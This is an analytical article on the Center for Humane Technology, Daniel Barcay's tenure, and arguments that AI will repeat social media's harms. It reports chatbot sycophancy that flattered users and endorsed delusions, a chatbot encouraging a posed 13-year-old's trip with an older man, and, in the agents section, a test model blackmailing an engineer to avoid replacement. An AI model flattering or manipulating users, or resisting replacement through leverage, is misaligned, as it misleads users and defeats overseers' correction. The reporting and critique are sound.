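# Daniel Barcay and the Center for Humane Technology's turn to AI

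## How the Center for Humane Technology moved from social media to AI

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that campaigns to change how technology companies design and release their products. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded it in 2018, and it became known for criticizing social media. Since 2023 it has worked mainly on artificial intelligence. Daniel Barcay, a software engineer who had worked at Google and at the satellite company Planet Labs, became executive director after this shift, in early 2024, and served until February 2026.

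CHT first targeted the attention economy, in which companies capture users' time and sell it to advertisers. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalled sending 50 colleagues a slide deck about the power that a few dozen designers held over everyone else's attention. The next day, he said, 150 people were reading it at once, and then 500. He blamed competition more than bad intentions. Companies measure engagement, or how much and how often people use a product, and a company that drops a compulsive feature such as autoplaying video loses users to a rival that keeps it.

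The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), in which all three founders appeared, brought this argument to a mass audience. Netflix counted 38 million households in the first month. Project Liberty's *AI's shift to the intimacy economy* (2025) gives a total of 100 million people in 189 countries, and the Milken Institute's biography of Tristan Harris gives more than 150 million. The household figure is the most reliable of the three, because Project Liberty counts CHT among its allies and the Milken biography is a speaker's profile. By any of these counts, few advocacy groups of CHT's size have reached so many people.

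### "The AI Dilemma"

By Harris's account, the turn to AI began in January 2023, when people inside the major AI labs phoned to tell him that the race between their companies was out of control and that a large jump in capability was coming. They meant GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. They asked him to use his contacts in Washington to raise the alarm. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* page gives a similar account but dates the approach to "the spring of 2023". January fits better, because Harris and Raskin were already giving a finished talk on 9 March. Harris described the callers without naming them, so this part of the story relies on his word.

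The talk, which The Singju Post transcribed in full, starts from three rules. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities. Raskin argued, for example, that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until cameras were mass-produced. The second is that if the technology confers power, it starts a race. The third is that if the participants do not coordinate, the race ends badly for everyone, because none of them can stop it alone.

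Harris then applied the rules to social media, which he called humanity's "first contact" with AI. The software that picks the next video on TikTok is a simple AI that predicts what will keep a person scrolling. Engineers told it to maximize engagement, and Harris attributed addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization and false news to that one instruction, though the engineers intended none of these harms. By the time the harms were obvious, teenagers' friendships, journalism and election campaigns all depended on the platforms, which made regulation very hard. Harris and Raskin called this entanglement, and it is their reason for wanting action on AI before the harms are clear.

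The "second contact" was with generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code, such as the models behind chatbots. Raskin said that image recognition, speech and robotics had been separate fields until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, a model design that can treat almost any kind of data as a language. After that, he said, an advance in one field carried over to the others. He showed software that could continue speaking in a stranger's voice from three seconds of audio, and described asking a GPT model to find a flaw in an email server's code and write a program to exploit it. He also said that as models grew, they gained abilities their makers had not predicted, such as arithmetic and answering questions in Persian. The argument was that companies were shipping products without knowing everything the products could do.

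AI companies were also releasing their products quickly. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft was building its chatbot into the Windows taskbar. Snapchat, which is popular with teenagers, had just added one, and Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with a man 18 years older. The chatbot encouraged the trip. This was probably the strongest evidence in the talk, because it concerned a product already on the market rather than a forecast. Harris and Raskin predicted that the race for attention would become a "race to intimacy", with companies competing to provide the closest relationship in a user's life.

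Harris turned last to institutions, complaining that almost nothing he had described was illegal and that lawmakers were relying on laws from the nineteenth century. His model for a better response was the way people had responded to nuclear weapons, with test-ban treaties and a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. The two men asked developers to slow the public release of large models while continuing research, and to show that a system was safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. They also passed on proposals they had heard from others to check who gets access to a model and to hold developers liable if their models leak and do damage.

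Parts of the talk were exaggerated. Raskin said 2024 would be "the last human election", by which he meant that the side with more computing power would win. The fact that campaigns already test messages on voters was weak evidence for this. But the requests at the end were fairly modest, and they follow from the points about racing and entanglement without relying on the more dramatic predictions.

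### The extinction statistic

Near the beginning, in the line that people remember, Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. He asked whether anyone would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

The number came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), the organizers contacted 4,271 experts, and only 3% of them, or 20% of those who responded to the survey, answered this question. The technology journalist Kara Swisher, who interviewed Harris after a presentation of the talk, said the question received around 150 answers.

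Those figures imply about 750 respondents in total, so more than four in five of the people contacted never took part. This is the main weakness, because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. The 20% figure is less of a problem than it sounds, because most of the other 80% had not refused to answer. AI Impacts showed many of its questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short. Harris also mentioned only extinction, while the question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

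Later evidence mostly supports the number. In late 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran a much larger survey, with 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share was highest when the question mentioned losing control. Only about 15% of those invited responded, so there is still doubt about whether the respondents represent the field. A fair version of Harris's claim would be that about half of the AI researchers who answer this question put the risk at 10% or more.

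The plane comparison is weaker, because aircraft engineers can estimate a failure rate from tests and earlier planes, while AI researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. The computer scientist Noah Giansiracusa called the analogy "wildly misleading", The Daily Beast reported. Harris seemed to back away from the survey when Swisher pressed him on it, saying "Don't trust one survey". Yet a few weeks later he and several co-authors, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, published an opinion article in *The New York Times* that opened with the same comparison.

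The statistic was also an odd one to include, because early in the talk Harris and Raskin said they had not come to discuss an AI that outgrows human control, although Raskin called that a real concern. Their subject was the hurried release of products into a society not ready for them. A survey about losing control of AI has very little bearing on that subject, and the main argument does not depend on it.

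### The charge of a panic-driven pivot

The Daily Beast used the statistic in a broader attack. Its article argued that critics of social media had built careers on predicting social collapse, then lost their audience in 2023 to AI safety researchers with more frightening predictions. The critics "hastily adjusted their messaging to compete", which on this view meant that CHT was itself competing in the attention economy. The article also objected that the talk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons left no room to weigh benefits against risks, and it listed cases in which excessive caution had done harm, such as the campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Steven Levy of *Wired* had already made a similar complaint in "How to Start an AI Panic".

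The article is careless in places. It puts the talk a month after the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but the recorded version predates GPT-4's release and therefore the letter. And the talk did discuss AI's benefits. Raskin mentioned his own project to decode animal communication with AI, and Harris closed by predicting new medical discoveries.

CHT's best answer is that it had always studied the incentives behind products, and social media was one example. Raskin argued in the talk that tackling addiction, disinformation and mental health one at a time is "whack-a-mole", because the same competition keeps producing new harms. If recommendation systems are already a kind of AI, and if companies were about to race to release a stronger kind, then a group that had studied the first race had good reason to study the second. Concern about entanglement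 explains why CHT hurried. But when a group warns of damage before it is visible, others can't yet tell whether the warning is right.

CHT kept working on social media after it turned to AI, which suggests it wasn't just following the newest fear. Its press list for September 2023 includes an Illinois state hearing with social media experts as well as interviews about the AI race. In CHT's *This Moment in AI* (August 2024), Harris and Raskin reviewed developments in AI since the talk and also reported that the Senate had passed a bill on children's online safety.

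According to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology* page, contributions rose from $2.2 million in the year to June 2022 to $9.6 million in the year to June 2023. The turn to AI thus coincided with the best fundraising year in CHT's history. But fewer than four months of that year came after the talk, the public figures do not identify the donors or their reasons, and contributions fell back to $3.3 million the year after. Overall, the criticism of CHT's rhetoric seems mostly right, but the claim about its motives seems weak, since CHT was making its argument about incentives years before AI became fashionable.

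### Barcay takes over

By the end of 2023, Harris had given the talk, signed the open letter and been invited to a Senate meeting on AI with Bill Gates and Elon Musk. On 22 February 2024, the How I Built This episode *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024) introduced him as someone who had moved from the harms of social media to the dangers of AI. Barcay started in March 2024, according to The Org's *Daniel Barcay* listing, and Project Liberty, which interviewed him in 2025, also dates his leadership to early 2024. The founders had therefore turned the organization toward AI before Barcay began running it.

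Barcay's background is in engineering rather than advocacy. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Daniel Barcay* page, at Google he worked on Google Earth, did machine learning research and helped build Latitude, a service for sharing one's location with friends. He was later chief technology officer of Thiel Macro, where he built predictive models of world markets, and a product vice president at Planet Labs, which photographs the whole Earth daily. He also held a research fellowship at Antikythera, a Berggruen Institute program on the philosophy and geopolitics of large-scale computing.

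Two of these jobs bear fairly directly on what he later argued. At Google he saw from the inside how a large consumer technology company builds its products. *From Social Media to AI*, an episode of the Harvest Series podcast (Claverie, 2025), has a chapter on his decision to leave the company. Just before discussing AI agents that act on their own, the interview covers flash crashes, the sudden market collapses that automated trading can cause. That was a natural comparison for someone who had modeled markets for a living.

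Barcay seems to have been the first executive director who was not a founder. In the filings up to June 2024, the title moves back and forth between Harris and Fernando. Harris stayed on as president and Raskin as program advisor. An undated job advertisement from Barcay's tenure, the Center for Humane Technology's *Principal Liaison for Tristan Harris*, gives a rough picture of how the work was divided. Harris, whom CHT called a "public intellectual", handled research, writing, speeches, important relationships, special projects and fundraising. The new assistant would formally report to the chief operating officer, Julie Guirado, and keep Harris "in sync" with her and Barcay. So Barcay ran the organization while Harris, its best-known voice, worked partly separately. But Barcay also spoke for CHT in public and co-hosted its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, with Harris and Raskin. In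 the job advertisement, CHT also called the development and deployment of AI products its "primary focus".

The center was small compared with the AI industry. The figures below come from its tax filings. I took the first three years from ProPublica and the last from Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' returns.

| Year to June | Income | Spending | Executive director listed |
|---|---|---|---|
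| 2022 | $2,332,710 | $3,358,006 | Fernando |
| 2023 | $9,457,658 | $3,319,704 | Harris |
| 2024 | $3,581,637 | $6,329,475 | Fernando |
| 2025 | $5,785,317 | $5,807,076 | Barcay |

Spending nearly doubled in the year to June 2024, and CHT covered the $2.7 million shortfall with the previous year's surplus. Barcay was in charge for only the last four months of that year, so he was not responsible for most of the expansion. His name is missing from that year's filing, probably because nonprofits report pay by calendar year and he had earned nothing from CHT in 2023. In his first full fiscal year, income recovered, rising 62%, and CHT nearly broke even.

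In its tax filing for the year to June 2025, CHT reported 22 employees, counting everyone it paid during calendar 2024. Barcay was the highest paid, at $273,514 before benefits. CHT also reported that it had increased its work on AI education and policy. Its largest outside contracts reflected this work, with about $793,000 going to four communications contractors and $329,483 to the law firm Holland & Knight for legal and strategic work. Legal work became more important under Barcay, as CHT supported lawsuits against chatbot companies.

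On 2 February 2026, CHT announced that Guirado would succeed Barcay, who became a senior fellow after a little under two years in the post. CHT's undated profile of him still gives his old title, but Residence Tallard's *Daniel Barcay* page, for a residency he held in Paris that May and June, describes him as the former director. Guirado was an internal choice who, according to CHT's *Julie Guirado* profile, had worked as chief operating officer to connect its public communications to its policy work and litigation.

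## Why Barcay expected AI to repeat the harms of social media

Barcay's case starts from a feeling of recognition. The promises people were making about AI reminded him of the early optimism about social media. "With AI, we had this feeling of it was happening again," he told Project Liberty in October 2025. The argument behind the feeling has four steps:

1. A company's incentives, meaning the rewards and penalties that shape what it builds, predict the effects of its products better than its employees' intentions do.
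2. Social media companies made their money from attention, and their products did widespread harm as a result.
3. AI companies face a similar incentive, and their products affect people more deeply.
4. So AI will do similar harm by default, unless somebody changes the incentives.

All four claims recur in Barcay's writing and interviews from 2025, though he did not number them. The words "by default" matter because he did not think the harm was inevitable. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode he co-hosted, the economist Sam Hammond argued that major technologies and social upheaval come as a package deal. Barcay replied that societies can handle such transitions "radically better or radically worse", and that calling them a package deal ignores people's power to change the outcome.

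### Incentives and intentions

Barcay put incentives first partly because AI developers can produce manipulative software without meaning to. AI systems are "not built so much as grown", as Barcay wrote in *AI Is Capturing Interiority* (2025), because engineers train a model by rewarding some responses and penalizing others instead of writing its replies. If the reward depends on users' approval, the model can learn ways of winning approval that its developers did not choose.

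The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn challenged this way of thinking as a guest on *Echo Chambers of One*, a 2025 Center for Humane Technology episode that Barcay hosted. Pataranutaporn said that there is always someone behind a technology, with good or bad intentions, and that the public should ask who let it get out of control. This is a fair point about blame, but it does little to weaken the prediction that AI would repeat the harms of social media.

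A more serious problem is that "incentive" can cover almost anything. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris and Raskin said that profit alone does not explain the behavior of AI companies, many of which lose money. They said the companies are competing for dominance, and lawsuits seem minor by comparison. This is plausible, but if the incentive can be profit, user numbers, training data or dominance, one of them can easily be made to explain whatever a company has just done. Companies in the same market also behave differently. According to Harris, Google considered Character.AI's chatbots, which play fictional characters, too risky to offer itself. Incentives probably explain an industry's direction while leaving each company a fair amount of choice.

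### Did social media do the damage?

Few people dispute that social media companies sold attention and designed for engagement, but people disagree about the harm. The summary of Barcay's September 2025 radio interview in RNZ's *Why now's the time to put up guardrails around AI* (2025) treats the harm as settled: "Social media produced the most anxious and depressed generation we've ever seen."

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for this view in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Depression and self-harm among teenagers rose in the United States and several other countries from the early 2010s, just as smartphones and social media were taking over their free time. Some of the best causal evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee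 Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that already had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it, and found that students' mental health got worse once it arrived.

Other researchers think the effect is small or that cause and effect are reversed. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that young people who are already struggling may use social media more. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population, but that social media could harm some of them.

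A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Comparing heavy and light users also misses any effect on teenagers who stay offline while their friends' social lives move online. But the college study supports Barcay less than it seems to, because Facebook had no news feed in those years, so the harm to students could not have come from software choosing posts to keep them scrolling.

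Barcay's essay put more weight on compulsion and political division than on depression. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested part of this during the 2020 US election by switching some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reported that those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political views became no less polarized. There is good evidence that engagement-driven design increases use, and reasonable evidence that social media harms some people, but this does not establish that the design caused a generation's decline in mental health. The weaker claim still supports Barcay's warning about AI, though less strongly.

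### From attention to affection

Barcay thought chatbots changed what companies compete for, because a chatbot holds a conversation, whereas a social media feed learns what a person will watch. Software could now respond to a user's tone, infer their mood and detect friction in their relationships, so that "our social world is suddenly computable", as he put it. When several chatbots can answer a question well, people will choose between them on other grounds. Barcay told Project Liberty that they would end up with the one that "just gets you".

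Understanding someone takes personal information, so companies compete to collect it. Barcay's example was the memory feature that let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. Memory makes a chatbot more useful but also harder to leave, because a rival product starts without the user's history. A company that knows someone's fears and hopes is also well placed to sell them something, so Barcay compared a badly designed chatbot to a con man, who wins a victim's confidence before betraying it.

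The clearest case is the companion chatbot, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker intended that. Replika and Character.AI built their businesses around such relationships. Barcay described their appeal as "the pornography of human relationships". Unlike a friend, the chatbot is always available and never needs anything back. Robert Mahari, a researcher interviewed on the Lawfare podcast, worried that people who get used to constant praise will unlearn the give and take that other people expect.

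Barcay kept making this argument after he stepped down as director. In February 2026 the event series Synapse advertised his talk on "AI attachment disorders" in *We need a new phrase*. In a piece on what it calls the attachment economy, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) quoted the researcher Zak Stein on milder disorders of this kind, in which people come to prefer intimacy with machines. CHT's staff also wrote there of "millions quietly developing unhealthy dependencies". That is possible, but nobody has measured it. Pattie Maes, Pataranutaporn's colleague at MIT, said OpenAI had found that only a very small percentage of people using ChatGPT treated it like a lover or closest friend. She expected the share to be much higher on services built for companionship.

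### How flattery wins

Barcay worried most about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Compliments are the obvious form, but he thought the deeper problem was a model inferring what someone wants to believe and taking on the role of someone who believes it too.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has decided to skip her sister's wedding because her sister forgot her birthday, and asks whether she is right. The chatbot praises her for respecting herself, says the sister has made her priorities clear, and asks what else the sister has done. The woman feels understood. She remembers older grievances, gets sympathy for each, and is still typing an hour later. By then she is certain about skipping the wedding and has not spoken to her sister. A better reply would have acknowledged the hurt, pointed out that a missed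 wedding is hard to make up for, and suggested calling her sister first. That reply might have irritated her, and the conversation might have lasted five minutes.

The flattering reply scores much higher on messages sent or minutes spent, and users may well rate it higher too. If the company trains its next model on any of those signals, flattering replies become more common. In the Center for Humane Technology episode, Barcay worried about training that counts even the milliseconds someone stays engaged.

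Myra Cheng and colleagues tested something close to the wedding case in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Their experiments involved 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who used a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. This is strong evidence for Barcay's mechanism, because people preferred the replies that served them worse.

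He also pointed to April 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed users' delusions. Barcay called this "the logical outcome of training on human desires" rather than an isolated engineering error. OpenAI's later explanation partly supports his view. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained. Blatant flattery can drive customers away, but subtler flattery is harder to notice, so companies face less pressure to correct it.

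Barcay expected the problem to grow as AI assistants started writing and sorting people's messages to one another. He compared it to the way staff hide bad news from kings and chief executives because honesty is risky. With AI, billions of people could have an entourage like that. Users' expectations also matter. Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which people used the same chatbot after hearing that it was caring, manipulative or merely code. What they had heard changed how they talked to it, which changed how it responded.

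### Subscriptions and advertising

The parallel with social media has an obvious weak point. Facebook is free and sells advertising, while chatbot companies sell subscriptions. Heavy users who pay a flat monthly fee are less profitable, because every reply uses computing power. A subscription business might prefer customers who pay and rarely visit, as gyms do.

Barcay's guest Pataranutaporn suggested that paying customers should, in theory, have more control. Maes, another guest, answered that a subscription company still wants personal data, both for training and to keep customers from leaving. In the Center for Humane Technology episode, Harris and Raskin described another incentive. A company uses an impressive model to attract millions of users, shows the numbers to investors, and spends the investment on chips and engineers. It then uses these, along with the users' conversations, to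 build the next model. Even users who pay nothing are valuable in this cycle, which is how Harris and Raskin explained companies giving expensive AI tools to children. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to maximize minutes but do little to discourage companies from making people attached.

Advertising then removed much of the difference. In August 2025, Barcay wrote that Google, Perplexity and Microsoft were racing to put ads in their AI products. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Our Approach to Advertising and Expanding Access to ChatGPT*, the company promised to keep ads separate from answers and not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

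Barcay mainly feared that AI would persuade users within the conversation, where they can't tell advice from selling. A labeled ad below the answer is much milder. But once a company sells ads, it has an incentive to make conversations longer and more frequent so it can sell more ads, just as on social media. OpenAI has in effect promised to resist that incentive, though by Barcay's reasoning such a promise is hard to keep while competitors make money by following the incentive.

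### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

If Barcay was right, chatbots built for attachment should leave some people more isolated. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab together ran the largest early experiment on this, which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used ChatGPT in one of three forms (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

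People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

The researchers randomized the form and topic of the conversations, but participants decided how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use is a correlation. Maes acknowledged this when Barcay interviewed her, saying that lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make them lonelier, or both may happen in a loop. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is worse than not using one.

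A loneliness researcher's commentary in Fortune (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to answering this. Some participants texted with another person, some texted with a chatbot, and some kept a journal. Only those who texted with a person became significantly less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots cure loneliness, but it does not show that they cause it.

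How much this matters depends on how many people use chatbots for company. In *People are Lonelier than Ever. Enter AI* (2025), which introduces a conversation Barcay held at a conference for therapists, the Center for Humane Technology's staff called therapy and companionship the most common use of AI. OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT does not contradict this, since a person can ask a chatbot for comfort without treating it as a closest friend. The evidence supports Barcay's mechanism better than his predicted outcome. Experiments show that people prefer flattering chatbots and that flattery can worsen their judgment, but it is still unclear whether this will make society lonelier.

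### Flash crashes and autonomous agents

Barcay's second worry was that people would lose control of AI agents that write software or buy goods on their own. He linked this to sycophancy, which he called "just a gradation of deception". A model that learns to please people by misleading them might mislead them for other purposes too. He cited an Anthropic model that blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, but did not mention that this happened in a fictional test scenario.

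In his interview with Claverie, Barcay approached the subject through financial flash crashes. On 6 May 2010, according to IT Brew (2025), a sell order for 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion set off a chain reaction, and the Dow Jones fell by about 9% in roughly ten minutes. US regulators later found that a trading program had been selling at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. As prices fell, many firms' systems stopped trading and buyers disappeared.

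The programs were mostly following their instructions. The damage came from how they interacted, faster than anyone could step in, and Barcay probably drew this lesson for AI agents. If purchasing agents at a hundred hospitals detect that a drug is running short and each order extra, the shortage gets worse, which leads them to order even more. Competition makes such loops more likely because, as Raskin argued, a company that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. Agents that run on the same few models may also make the same mistake at once. A panel at the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session 4* (2026) discussed this possibility in financial markets. Parts of the internet were already filling up with AI-run accounts that talk to one another, as Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 443*.

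A chain reaction should be less likely to start among AI agents than among trading programs, because most agents do unrelated work, while trading programs all react to the same prices within milliseconds. If one did start, it could be more difficult to stop. In 2010 the fall ended after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the market took a little over half an hour to correct itself, according to Goehmann (2025). The internet has no central operator that could pause agents this way, and a leaked medical record can't be made private again.

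The blackmail case that Barcay cited does not fit the comparison either, because it involved a single model acting to avoid being replaced rather than many agents reacting to one another. It does support his worry about control.

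## How Barcay thought the Center could change AI's course

If incentives cause the harm, a nonprofit of CHT's size has to change them indirectly, because it can't outspend the investors. In Barcay's plan, CHT explains publicly how the industry works, and people who understand it demand something better. Their demand changes the law and the norms that engineers follow, and companies then find safer products more profitable than compulsive ones. Campaigners use the term "theory of change" for this kind of reasoning from an organization's activities to the result it wants.

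Suppose parents learn that a chatbot's maker trains it to keep teenagers talking. They complain to their state legislators, who pass a law letting families sue over the harm. The maker's insurer raises its premiums, and the maker decides it is cheaper to stop rewarding long conversations. This can work even if nobody at the company changes their mind about the practice.

In January 2025, Barcay hosted CHT's podcast alone to interview Srdja Popovic, a leader of the student movement that helped bring down the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević. Barcay said he had joined CHT to help explain the incentives and psychology behind new technology, and he asked why people put up with products that addict them and sell their data (Center for Humane Technology, 2025).

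The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) states that public demand can lead to law, but Barcay's belief in that link is an inference. According to the policy page of CHT's *What We Do*, raising awareness "builds the engaged constituencies needed for lasting political change". The main page of *What We Do* links law to what companies build, listing policy work, lawsuits and public campaigns as ways to shift incentives. Barcay's own argument about incentives implies the same link.

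In a letter to donors in December 2025, Barcay named three kinds of work: public awareness, private dialogue and policy. Private dialogue doesn't fit neatly into the four links, because a conversation with an executive or senator can change a decision without public demand. But access to powerful people guarantees little. Raskin recalled sitting across from "$6 trillion of wealth" at a Senate forum on AI, in a debate where people were "not even really talking to each other".

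### Turning knowledge into demand

Popovic said that fear keeps dictatorships in place and that apathy does the same in freer societies. Barcay saw a risk that a warning alarming enough to end apathy could leave people too frightened to act. He said CHT was trying to avoid this with demonstrations that made a coming problem feel real and let people think about a way out.

Popovic's own remedy was humor. His movement put Milošević's face on an old oil barrel, left it on a busy Belgrade street and invited passersby to pay a coin to hit it. The police would look weak if they left the barrel and ridiculous if they took it away, which they did. Barcay asked whether this could work against a set of economic incentives, with no single villain. Popovic cited the Yes Men, pranksters who issued a fake apology from Volkswagen for cheating on emissions. But that prank embarrassed one company over something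 it had done, and it is harder to mock a market in which every company has a reason to do the same thing.

Barcay's more useful advice was to pick one concrete abuse that angers people on the left, right and center. Raskin's test of Snapchat's chatbot fits this well. Barcay wanted to reach a "missing middle" between people who would shut AI down and people who would remove all restraints on it. Harris's public message was more urgent. In The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he urged citizens to push back immediately.

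Popovic also described a protest in Chile under the dictator Augusto Pinochet, when people in Santiago walked and drove at half speed during one rush hour. It was legal, and everyone could see how many others had joined in. Game theorists call the result common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. Harris built his April 2025 TED talk on this idea. In the text the Center published, he argued that "the rational choice is to coordinate" once everyone knows that everyone considers the present course insane.

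### Individuals, engineers and lawmakers

In his interview with Claverie, which covered what different groups could do, Barcay's closing advice to individuals was to use AI, but consciously. The interview's summary ends with the question of whether people are using it to become who they want to be. For example, the woman deciding whether to skip her sister's wedding might ask the chatbot to argue the sister's side. This is good advice, but to follow it she has to resist a product that its maker may have trained to please her. If incentives matter more than intentions, as Barcay believed, users' good intentions will not be enough either.

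The interview covered product liability, which lawmakers can use to make companies answer for harm from defective products, and codes of responsibility for engineers. A company can easily replace an engineer who refuses to build a manipulative feature, but this is harder if the replacement has to follow the same code. A code without penalties would probably do little. An article in Lawfare describes a strong version, in which a profession writes its own rules, revokes the licenses of members who break them, and lets courts judge engineers by a malpractice standard, as they judge doctors. Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a legal scholar, argues that changing the legal standard is unlikely to reform AI development without self-governing institutions and a change in engineers' culture. Neither proposal is Barcay's.

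### The narrow path

CHT calls its goal the narrow path, a course between the uncontrolled spread of AI's power and its concentration in a few hands. Harris explained it in the TED talk with two axes, which he called "Let It Rip" and "Lock It Down". Under "Let It Rip", everyone gets powerful AI, which would probably lead to chaos, with more fraud, hacking and biological weapons. Under "Lock It Down", a few companies or governments control AI, which would probably lead to dystopia. On the narrow path, power comes with matching responsibility at every level.

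The idea has several sources. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, traced it to *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are strong enough to check each other. Raskin told Hammond that Harris's TED talk had borrowed from one of Hammond's talks, which had borrowed from "The AI Dilemma".

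In the book, state and society both keep getting stronger, so staying in the corridor takes constant adjustment. Harris's version mostly describes what to avoid. He admitted that people might have to look for another path "even if we don't know what it is yet". His first steps included limits on manipulative companion chatbots for children and protection for whistleblowers. These seem sensible, but they leave open the hardest question on his two axes, who should have the most powerful models.

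### The X-ray glasses

Hammond made the choice more concrete in June 2025, when Barcay and Raskin interviewed him for the Center for Humane Technology. He asked listeners to imagine waking up to find that everyone had glasses that could see through walls and clothing. Society could respond in three ways:

- **Change its norms.** People get used to having no privacy, and to nudity.
- **Protect itself.** They line their homes with copper and wear leaded underwear.
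- **Regulate.** The government confiscates the glasses and perhaps keeps some for itself.

Hammond expected a mixture of the three. The one outcome he ruled out was no change at all.

Barcay disliked each of these as a complete answer. If everyone keeps the glasses, burglars can see which houses are empty. If only the government has them, officials can spy on anyone. If people simply adapt, they have to throw out the norms their society rests on and invent new ones. He wanted a path that avoided all three outcomes.

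Barcay's list differs slightly from Hammond's. He included self-protection in a general complaint about adapting, although people who line their walls with copper spend money but keep their privacy. Self-protection is probably the least bad of the three responses, and Barcay seemed to agree elsewhere. He told Popovic that CHT was "on team technology" when an invention helped defenders more than attackers. Raskin likewise wanted an "Apollo mission" to strengthen society's defenses, because he thought private investors would pay for them too late. A reasonable policy for the glasses would combine shielded walls, a law against spying, and licenses for doctors and rescue workers.

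### Hammond's package deal

Hammond was less sure that people can choose such combinations. He argued that free markets produced the Industrial Revolution, which then made large bureaucracies and welfare states necessary, so nobody could have the growth without the bigger government. He expected AI to change institutions just as much, but faster. For example, if everyone has an AI lawyer, lawsuits could overwhelm the courts unless they adopt AI judges or are replaced by private services. He also thought some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable, which left the question of how to limit it.

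Barcay's reply, that such changes can go better or worse, is compatible with much of this. Every rich industrial country ended up with public schools, pensions and a large state, which supports Hammond. But some became democracies and others dictatorships while using much the same machines, which supports Barcay. Technology seems to determine which problems a society must solve, but not how well it solves them.

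Hammond had warned in his own writing that rapid technological change tends to produce utopian movements that end badly, and Barcay suggested that letting AI run through institutions such as the drug regulator was one of them. Hammond answered that utopians think they know how things will turn out, while he favored experiments and quick feedback. He wanted to oversee AI labs more strictly and clear away many old rules in other industries. Barcay liked the idea of AI tools in government but worried about installing systems that nobody fully understood.

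Hammond and Barcay agreed that building superintelligence, a single system far better than humans at everything, is a choice. Hammond called it an ideological goal, and Barcay said that people could choose to make AI more like a tool. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI interviewed by the Carnegie Council, similarly says that technology reflects human decisions about what to build. Hammond's agreement matters more than hers because he had argued that technologies come as packages.

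It also creates a difficulty for CHT. Hammond saw little market demand for superintelligence and thought a few chief executives with a near-religious ambition would decide whether to build it. If he is right, changing what the market rewards may not stop them. Legal limits might, but they would have to prohibit building superintelligence.

### When awareness does not become law

CHT had already tried to turn awareness into law with *The Social Dilemma*, but Congress passed no broad law on social media design in the years that followed. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, a useful law that makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent but does not regulate engagement-driven design.

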